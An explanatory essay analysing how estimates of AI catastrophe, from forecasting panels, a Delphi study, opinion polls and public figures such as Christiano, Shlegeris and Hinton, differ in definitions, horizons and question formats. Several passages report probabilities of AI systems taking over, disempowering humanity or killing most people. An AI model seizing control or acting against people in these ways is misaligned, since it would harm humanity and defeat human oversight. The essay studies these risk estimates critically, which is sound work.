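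The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave a median probability of 62% to an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it occurs, would happen by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives overall probabilities of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Respondents most often expected such an event to involve errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks.

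The global question used the same 10% death threshold as the 2022 tournament and asked forecasters to assume a particular speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The experts' medians were:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
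|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For the same date, 2050, experts gave the smaller event a 62% probability and the global one 5%, even under rapid progress. The panel expects most serious AI accidents to stop far short of a global catastrophe. Some forecasters wrote that they expected this because smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protections before a larger one could happen.

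The institute summarises the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figures differ by a factor of 12.5. None of the six numbers is an overall probability of catastrophe, which also depends on how likely each scenario is. If a forecaster considered slow and rapid progress equally likely and ruled out anything in between, the experts' 2050 figures would give

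0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%

The difference may not be due to speed alone. A forecaster who imagines rapid progress may also imagine weak regulation or an international race, and raise their estimate for those reasons.

The panel also forecast catastrophes from any cause. Under rapid progress, the experts' median probability of one by 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for one from AI. To avoid dividing one median by another, the institute calculated each person's ratio of AI risk to total risk. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Part of the disagreement was again over attribution. People who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine.

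Thresholds can measure political harm as well as deaths or money. In the same wave, the institute asked how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them. This outcome can be checked, but it involves people losing power to other people rather than to AI, and an authoritarian government can later fall.

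### A catastrophe with ten definitions

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the Delphi study behind the 21.5% in Scribner's chart, was designed to cover intangible harms as well as deaths and financial losses. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. This one recruited 272 experts for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts who knew that area divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

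The full scale, which MIT FutureTech has published, describes each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them are enough to show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
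| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or lasting authoritarian rule |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were supposed to rate it by the most severe one. Any one of ten kinds of harm could therefore make a risk "catastrophic", including a global loss of privacy or a global breakdown of trust. The category also has no upper limit, so a million deaths and human extinction get the same rating.

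When the experts assumed that governments and organisations would add no further protections, their mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was above 10% for 18 of the 24 AI risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the centralisation of power. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" protections, the mean stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. The study reports means rather than medians because it averages whole probability distributions.

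Saeri and colleagues doubt that the descriptions at each level are equally bad. They suggest that lasting authoritarian rule may belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The mismatch is easy to see lower on the scale, where the "severe" level includes both a company losing $200 million and an authoritarian takeover. They also say that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss, or imagined different routes to the same level. The 12.8% for false or misleading information seems unlikely to mostly reflect fears of a million deaths, but we can't confirm this because the answers don't show which part of a level's description each expert had in mind.

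The financial threshold for a catastrophe was $10 billion in pilot testing, but Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion after realising that some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage each year. This left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category. They warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line, which they describe as only a reference point.

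The smaller event in the expert panel falls into two categories on this scale. An accident that kills 50 people is "substantial", but an outage that costs $100 billion is "catastrophic". Because $100 billion is paired with 50 deaths in one study and a million in the other, their implied exchange rates between money and lives differ by a factor of 20,000.

The University of Queensland (2026) presented the result to the public as "at least a 10 per cent chance" of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The financial loss alone would meet this threshold, so the figure is not the probability of a million deaths. The public statement also reduces 18 separate estimates, one for each risk, to a single figure. If each risk had a 10% probability and all 18 were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 −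 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. The risks overlap heavily. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability.

The Delphi study compares its results with the 2022 tournament, where estimates of catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. It attributes part of the difference to its lower threshold of one million deaths, rather than the tournament's 800 million. That explanation leaves out the other nine kinds of harm the Delphi study counted. The tournament counted only deaths, so the risk of a financial crash or a worldwide surveillance state could raise the Delphi estimates without affecting the tournament's.

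### The estimates in order of severity

The table below orders the outcomes by the number of deaths that would be enough to meet each definition. Three of them can also occur without deaths, so their position is only a convention. Existential catastrophe comes just before extinction because it also includes a collapse with survivors. All figures are medians except those from the Delphi study.

| Outcome | Possible without deaths? | Horizon and condition | Estimate | Source |
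|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Yes | By 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or comparable intangible harm | Yes | 2025–2030, no added protections | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks; highest 21.5% (means) | Saeri and colleagues |
| Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | No | By 2100, slow or rapid progress | Experts 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) | Forecasting Research Institute |
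| Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | No | By 2100, 2022 tournament | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Population halved, very low well-being, or extinction | Yes | By 2100 | Sceptics 7.6%, concerned 35% | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Population halved, very low well-being, or extinction | Yes | By 3023 | Sceptics 30%, concerned 40% | Rosenberg and colleagues |
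| Over 60% of humanity dead within five years | No | By 2100 | Sceptics 1%, concerned 32% | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | No | By 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people alive) | No | By 2100, 2022 tournament | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | Rosenberg and colleagues |

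## What do opinion polls and public figures' estimates measure?

Opinion polls usually report the share of people who worry about an outcome or call it likely, whereas the forecasting panels collected a probability from each person. Poll questions rarely give a date or a number of deaths for the outcome. Public figures give probabilities, but often in interviews, without defining the event.

### What the polls asked

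In late September 2026, two polls found the same percentage of Americans worried about different things. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Eight days later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The match is a coincidence. Mass unemployment would seriously harm society without threatening anyone's survival, and the Reuters/Ipsos question is partly about how companies behave.

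Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. "Could potentially threaten" is also weak wording, since a person can worry about a possible threat and still expect humanity to survive it. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of weapons or terrorism rather than an AI takeover.

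CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This outcome has no minimum size, so it includes harms much smaller than human extinction, such as one serious injury. But the AI has to act on its own, so the outcome would leave out some causes of extinction, such as a terrorist attack planned with AI's help that killed everyone.

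The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity as "almost certain", 20% as "significant" and 26% as "moderate". These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to two thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Landymore describes the 17% as almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out, which is a much weaker belief than being almost certain that it will.

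A year earlier, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) had asked 1,770 adults how likely several predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely", a total of 53% after rounding.

| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
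| Politico, in Anadolu Agency | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| CBS News | September 2026 | Worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people | "Most" |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Lange | September 2026 | Worried that AI companies have done too little to prevent serious harm to society | 73% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

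### Why 53% is not a probability

The 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll is a share of people, like the 36% of computational linguists who agreed that an AI catastrophe is plausible. To turn it into a probability, we'd need to know what each person meant by "somewhat likely". The table below applies two invented interpretations to the real answers.

| Answer | Share of respondents | Cautious reading | Alarmed reading |
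|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Somewhat likely | 34% | 10% | 60% |
| Not very likely | 32% | 1% | 20% |
| Not likely at all | 14% | 0% | 1% |
| **Median probability** | | **10%** | **60%** |
| **Mean probability** | | **14%** | **45%** |

If a poll finds that the public thinks AI is "somewhat likely" to destroy humanity, the typical person could put the probability at 10% or at 60%. A 10% chance of everyone dying is high enough that people could reasonably call it "somewhat likely".

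Other answers in the same survey suggest that at least some people used the word loosely. While 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least 6% called destruction likely without expecting a mostly negative effect. That makes little sense if "likely" means "more likely than not", but someone who puts the probability at 15% might well expect the good and bad effects to balance out.

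Also, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24% must have called both predictions likely. Both could come true, since people could lose control of machines no more intelligent than themselves, but I doubt a quarter of the public had this in mind. More probably, many respondents judged each prediction separately, or used "likely" to mean "quite possible".

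The answer options also matter. The Yahoo/YouGov question recorded no "not sure" answers, so undecided people had to pick one of the answers offered. In the Politico poll, about 15% of respondents chose none of the three higher answers and none of the lowest.

### Why the polls do not form a trend

These polls asked different questions, so a chart combining their results could misleadingly show alarm doubling in under two years. In late 2024, MarketingProfs reports, a YouGov survey found 36% of Americans concerned that AI might end the human race. In October 2025, 53% called destruction likely. In mid-September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, and at the end of that month 73% were concerned about a possible threat to survival. The change of question probably accounts for most of the last ten-point rise, which took about two weeks.

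"Destroy humanity" is also less clear than "end the human race". Some respondents will take it to mean that everyone dies, and others that civilisation collapses or that people lose whatever makes them human. "Harm people" covers all of those and much smaller events. AI harming people can't be less likely than AI destroying humanity, but fewer respondents may worry about it, because worry also depends on how bad an outcome is.

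Measuring a trend requires asking the same question repeatedly over time. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The 36% from late 2024 comes from a later survey on the same outcome, so concern appears to have fallen before YouGov reported a new increase after March 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026 concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The invented chart would show neither the earlier fall nor the political split.

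A small change to this question makes the comparison harder. YouGov has also asked whether people are concerned that "a technology" will end the human race, and 41% were. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should be concerned about technology in general as about AI, yet 46% were concerned about AI in 2023. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, and naming AI may also bring the danger to mind.

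The research organisation Rethink Priorities got a far smaller figure in 2023 by asking people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction. It estimated that 4% of US adults would pick AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. Someone who thought AI had a 20% chance of causing extinction and nuclear war a 25% chance would pick nuclear war. The 4% is therefore compatible with YouGov's 46% from the same year, and neither measures how likely the public thinks extinction is.

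### Six quoted numbers

Lists of p(doom) values usually give one number per person. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is more useful than most because it quotes the speakers. It includes five of the six estimates below, and the sixth, Amodei's, comes from a 2023 podcast interview.

| Person | Probability | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
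|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Things go "really quite catastrophically wrong" | None | None |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | About 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | None | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | Over 50% | "the existential threat" | None | None |
| Victoria Krakovna, 2023 | About 20% | She herself dies from AI | By 2100 | None |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | Someone builds such AI, and builds it badly |
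| Emad Mostaque, 2024 | 50% | AI systems "wiping us all out" | "undefined time period" | Developers keep their current approach |

Amodei, Bengio and Krakovna could all appear in a list at around 20%. Amodei's range covers civilisation-scale disasters, including those caused by people and states misusing AI as well as by failures of the AI itself. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, did not define "catastrophic" in the quoted passage. Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was asked by an interviewer about her own death. That question would cover a fatal accident with an AI-controlled car, but it would cover an extinction in the 2090s only if she was still alive.

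The outcome Hinton's estimate refers to is even less certain than the table suggests, because the words "of the existential threat" are an insertion in square brackets. The list presents "more than 50 percent" as his personal estimate, but he has also given the 10% to 20% that Scribner quotes. The two may be compatible, because a person's own view can differ from the number they give after allowing for colleagues who disagree. Anyone who lists a single number for Hinton has to choose between them, and the choice changes the listed estimate by a factor of at least 2.5.

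Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave two numbers that differ by a factor of ten and added that nobody had a good estimate. In 2023, Jan Leike, who now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, accepted an interviewer's range of 10% to 90%. If the list gave a single number for either man, its author would have made that number up.

Second-hand numbers are even less reliable. Hinton has said that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident of disaster, but the list's compilers deny this and call that much confidence "insane".

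The compilers also object to p(doom) itself. One person may give a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. The compilers would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society. This seems right to me, at least for numbers meant to inform policy, because only the second person thinks regulation could remove most of the risk.

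### Christiano's 22%, 20% and 46%

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, published separate estimates for several outcomes because people kept confusing them. He gave a 22% probability of an AI takeover. He also gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity would have "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years.

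*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out the parts of the first two. The 22% consists of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by AI that those systems build. The 20% consists of 11% for deaths caused by a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars. The 46% adds three parts, as *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* also shows:

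22% (takeover) + 9% (most people die without a takeover) + 15% (other permanent mistakes) = 46%

The 15% includes humanity "driving ourselves crazy", creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Christiano told a reader that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, so the estimates fit approximately into four groups:

| | AI takeover | No takeover |
|---|---|---|
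| **Most humans die within ten years** | 11% | 9% |
| **Most humans survive, but the future is permanently damaged** | 11% | 15% |

Of the 46%, 26 percentage points are for futures in which most people survive those ten years. Even the 20% isn't an estimate of extinction, because by "most" Christiano meant more than half of humanity, so a disaster that left three billion people alive would count. He was slightly inconsistent about the 9%. As part of the 20%, it is the probability that most humans die, but he labelled it "additional extinction probability" when he counted it towards the 46%. He later acknowledged that he had been imprecise.

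The If Anyone Builds It list defines p(doom) as the probability of "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes" and includes both of Christiano's estimates, 20% and 46%, with their wording. Mostaque's 50% for everyone being wiped out appears near them, and the compilers note below the estimates that everyone quoted signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. A reader who copied each person's highest number would put Christiano just behind Mostaque. But Christiano's probability of extinction can't exceed his 20% for most people dying, so the 46% would be at least 2.3 times too high as an extinction estimate for those ten years.

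Christiano also told readers to treat his numbers as having only half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The numbers reflect his expectation that people will try to prevent a disaster. He would have raised the 15% for human-built systems to about 50% had he assumed that nobody would make any effort to avoid a takeover, although he doubted that this assumption was fully coherent.

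### What Christiano said in 2026

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the loss of control he warned of in September would follow a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities, and saw a "meaningful risk" of it "in the very near term". The acceleration would come from AI systems taking over AI research. He thought full automation of that research could take from several months to several years. In that passage he gave no probability for the loss of control.

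In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said in November that the risk of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He put the risk well above 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that slowed them significantly. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. Dividing 10% by one third does not give his estimate of the chance that superintelligence would take over, because only the one-in-three figure assumes no slowdown.

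*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) presents Christiano's comparison as a point estimate. Christiano was choosing between orders of magnitude, and on a logarithmic scale anything above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%. "Next year" in the title could also mean calendar year 2027, but he meant the following twelve months.

In a lecture reported the same day as the interview, he gave a higher number for a broader outcome. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, AI misalignment would stop members of the audience from living normally because they were dead, enslaved or affected by "collateral damage". A failed takeover that left a city without power for months would count, so 20% is compatible with a 10% risk of takeover.

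Christiano also said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". Wilkins opens by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of avoiding a "world-ending" takeover in the next year or so. Wilkins omits the condition about speed, adds the one-year horizon from the 20% estimate, and adds that the takeover would end the world. Christiano also said that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most people in the room would die. He gave no date in the quoted remark, but Wilkins describes him as warning that this will be true within months.

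The main change since 2023 is the time horizon. Christiano told Patel that what had been a hypothetical risk at some future time was now a severe risk over the next 6 to 12 months. A 10% risk in one year could be part of the earlier 22% if he now expects powerful AI much sooner. We can't tell from these remarks alone whether his overall probability of takeover has also risen.

### From takeover to extinction

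Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has put the probability of an AI takeover within ten years at 35%. To get from there to extinction, we need an estimate of what happens after a takeover. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt supplies one in Redwood Research's notes on fatalities from AI takeover: he expects about half of all people to die on average, and gives extinction a probability of about 25%. Multiplying gives

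0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75% for a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction

0.35 × 0.50 = 17.5% of humanity killed, on average, as a result of such a takeover

At today's population, the second figure is about 1.4 billion expected deaths. Greenblatt's two numbers also imply that takeovers without extinction kill an average of one third of humanity, so such a takeover could still be the deadliest event in history. The 25% of takeovers that end in extinction account for 25 of his 50 percentage points, so the other 75% must account for the remaining 25.

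The 8.75% is the probability that AI systems seize control within ten years and cause extinction, even if the extinction comes decades later. The probability of extinction within ten years should be lower if some of the deaths would come after that. The 8.75% is also not the total probability of extinction from AI, because it leaves out later takeovers and extinction without any takeover, for example through a war fought with AI-designed weapons.

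The multiplication also combines two people's beliefs. Greenblatt's 25% applies to the kinds of takeover he considers likely, and Shlegeris may be picturing faster or more violent ones. The product would be 3.5% if the chance of extinction after a takeover were 10%, and 17.5% if it were 50%.

Christiano's 2023 estimates of deaths after a takeover are similar. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people die because of one, which implies a 50% chance that most people die if AI takes over. Greenblatt's figure is the average share of humanity killed, which he put at half, but Christiano told a reader that his probability of most people dying was fairly close to the fraction he expected to die.

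Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% by Greenblatt's 25% gives about 9%, which is lower than Hubinger's "more than 10%" for everyone dying within a decade, although the 35% alone looks much more pessimistic. Hubinger's number is higher even though his deadline applies to the deaths themselves.

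## Do respondents answer the question as written?

Estimates can be compared by their definitions only if respondents used those definitions, and some do. At the February 2026 summit on existential risk, the organisers asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, which they defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Several attendees noticed that this includes physical jobs, such as construction and hairdressing, and gave later dates for that reason. One said their dates would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only computer jobs.

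The organisers gave no such definition of "permanent human disempowerment", and attendees supplied their own.

### What counts as disempowerment

One attendee did not count a future as disempowerment if "reflected human preferences" still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, which excludes a deliberate handover to a successor species that shares many human values. A third, who thought permanent disempowerment need not be bad, apparently counted some futures that turn out well. A fourth found the term hard to define because most people have limited control over how they spend their time even today.

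How attendees read the question could change their answers a lot. Suppose two attendees both put 10% on extinction, 10% on AI systems taking control and discarding human values, and 20% on AI systems taking control and keeping them. An attendee who counts all three outcomes would answer 40%, while one who leaves out the third because human values survive would answer 20%. Few published answers come with an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the spread, from 5% to 95%, comes from different readings of the question.

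A small poll on an online forum for effective altruists was designed to measure the differences directly. Voters saw a list of outcomes, ordered roughly from worst to best, and picked the mildest one they would still call doom. The outcomes ranged from a catastrophe of suffering and extinction, through AI systems keeping a thousand humans alive in a space station, to a richer but more unequal world. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom.

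For some people, most of their p(doom) depends on whether disempowerment counts. One participant put 15% on a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 60% on disempowerment without one, both assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. That person's p(doom) is 15% by the majority's definition and 75% if disempowerment is included.

The poll is weak evidence about how common each definition is. Its voters chose to take part, and even a random sample of 21 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 60% to 92%. The list also said that human welfare increases rapidly in the bloodless AI takeovers. People who wouldn't call that doom might still use the word for a takeover that left everyone poor and under surveillance.

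### Support theory

In 2023, AI researchers gave a higher median probability when asked about loss of control (10%) than when asked about AI advances in general (5%). Vague wording can't fully explain the difference, since both versions described the outcome in the same words. One possible explanation comes from a theory in psychology.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994. It treats a judged probability as a comparison between two descriptions:

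P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

P(A, B) is the probability a person gives to A rather than B, when exactly one of them must be true. The support, s, is how strong the case for each seems to that person. Support belongs to the description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can have different amounts of it. In particular, if A₁ and A₂ are mutually exclusive and together make up A, then

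s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

People tend to judge an event more likely when its parts are listed, an effect called subadditivity. The list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others easier to imagine. Suppose "AI causes extinction" has a support of 5 for someone, and "AI does not cause extinction" has 95. The judged probability of extinction is 5/(5 + 95), or 5%. If a researcher instead describes the event as "extinction through loss of control or through deliberate misuse", and each part has a support of 5, the probability rises to 10/(10 + 95), or about 9.5%.

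Tversky and Koehler tested the idea by asking Stanford students to estimate the probability that a person chosen at random from those who died in the United States the previous year had died of a given cause. Each student judged either a broad category or its parts. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave a mean estimate of 58%. Those who judged the parts gave, on average, 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

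The extra detail made the students more accurate in this case, because natural causes account for roughly nine in ten American deaths. It made them less accurate about unnatural causes, where their mean estimate was 32% for the broad category but their estimates for its parts added up to 53%. So even if detail raised the AI researchers' answers, we still wouldn't know whether 5% or 10% is closer to the truth.

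The AI survey also differs from the Stanford experiment because Grace and her team named one cause instead of listing them all. Subadditivity allows one part to have more support than the whole, but doesn't require it. A closer precedent is an experiment that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. One group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group estimated the probability of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, so the narrower event was rated about 40% more likely. In the AI survey, naming loss of control raised the mean by about 20%.

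Chance and rounding could explain the AI result instead. Suppose the wording made no difference, and about 48% of researchers would have answered 10% or more to either version. Because so many people choose 5% or 10%, small chance differences between the groups could then move a group's median from one to the other. In groups of the survey's size, chance alone would put the general group's median below 10% and the loss-of-control group's at 10% about 15% of the time. The four-percentage-point difference in the share answering 10% or more is only 1.7 standard errors, so it isn't convincing on its own either.

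The difference in means, and the fact that the same two medians appeared in 2022, are still evidence that the shift wasn't due to chance alone. Support theory could explain it, and so could respondents assuming that control had already been lost.

Detail can also push estimates the other way. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. Before the occupations question, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last automated. In the terms of support theory, these earlier questions had led them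 to consider reasons why full automation might take a long time.

The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, and Grace and her team don't know what caused it. They suggest that some respondents may have considered when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only what was feasible. The ambiguity also affects the survey's question about an "extremely bad" long run, which assumes that machines can do every task. A respondent who expects such machines in the 2040s may picture a very different world from one who expects them next century.

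### Percentages and odds

The form of the answer has the largest known effect on what respondents report. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts.

The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that the researchers then went back to the same people and showed them eight to ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X".

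| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Percentage answer ÷ "1 in X" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The same people answered both times, so differences between samples can't explain this. But the researchers changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Separating the two effects would take at least two more groups, one giving percentages after seeing rare events and one giving odds after seeing only common ones.

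The examples clearly affected some answers. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list and repeated the exercise, several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. Karger thought these people might be very poor at judging small probabilities, or might just be trying to communicate that the risk is very low. In the second case, neither "1 in 15 million" nor "5%" is a measure of what the respondent believes.

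The answer format probably matters too. People generally perceive "5%" as less likely or less risky than "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone who wants to express a small risk might therefore write 5% when asked for a percentage, but choose odds much longer than 1 in 20 when asked for odds. This effect alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 750,000. The "1 in X" format isn't obviously better, since the same article advises communicators against using it to compare risks.

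Karger gave Lina Khan's estimate as an example of how loosely people use percentages. Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and then put the probability at about 15%.

When Karger spoke in September 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. AI researchers' forecasts of dates do change with the format of the question. In the 2023 survey, some respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, while others gave its probability by fixed dates. For machines that can do every task, answers in the first format implied a wait of 17 years, and answers in the second implied 34. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 round, describes format effects in all of its prediction questions. These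 effects are far smaller than the one in the public survey, but they concern dates, and no one knows how a change of format would affect experts' answers about very small probabilities.

Researchers can test which format works best by asking about events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings. Karger described early results from one such experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats produced more accurate forecasts than others. The experiment had only a few hundred participants at that point.

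### A share of votes reported as a probability

Researchers can also misdescribe the question they asked. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. The survey had actually asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

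Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, illustrated the problem with a question that asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular volcano has erupted since 2025. Nearly all of them will give the same answer, whether yes or no. A person who puts the probability of an eruption at slightly over 50% might therefore answer "100%".

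The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through the AI version. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They also think the panel would pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress had been rapid, and with 20% probability if it hadn't. Their probability that the panel picks "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

Suppose instead that 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 20% would if it were not. The expected share is also 36%, but the most likely share is 20%, because progress probably won't be rapid. The institute penalises the square of the error, so the expert's best answer is 36%. It would be 20% if the penalty were proportional to the error. Both answers differ from the 23% chance that the expert gives to rapid progress.

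Probably few respondents did this calculation. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what respondents should estimate. One respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread the question. The published answers may therefore mix probabilities of rapid progress with predictions of how other people will vote.

The institute accepted the criticism. By early December 2025 it had corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but that it can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts. Karger added that the question separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what their peers are likely to conclude.

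Those are good reasons to include such a question, but it can't replace asking about AI progress directly. As titotal points out, two experts could both answer 50% for different reasons, one because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and the other because they expect the panel to vote at random. titotal recommends asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that the institute can score. Both sides agree that the error doesn't affect most of the report's findings.

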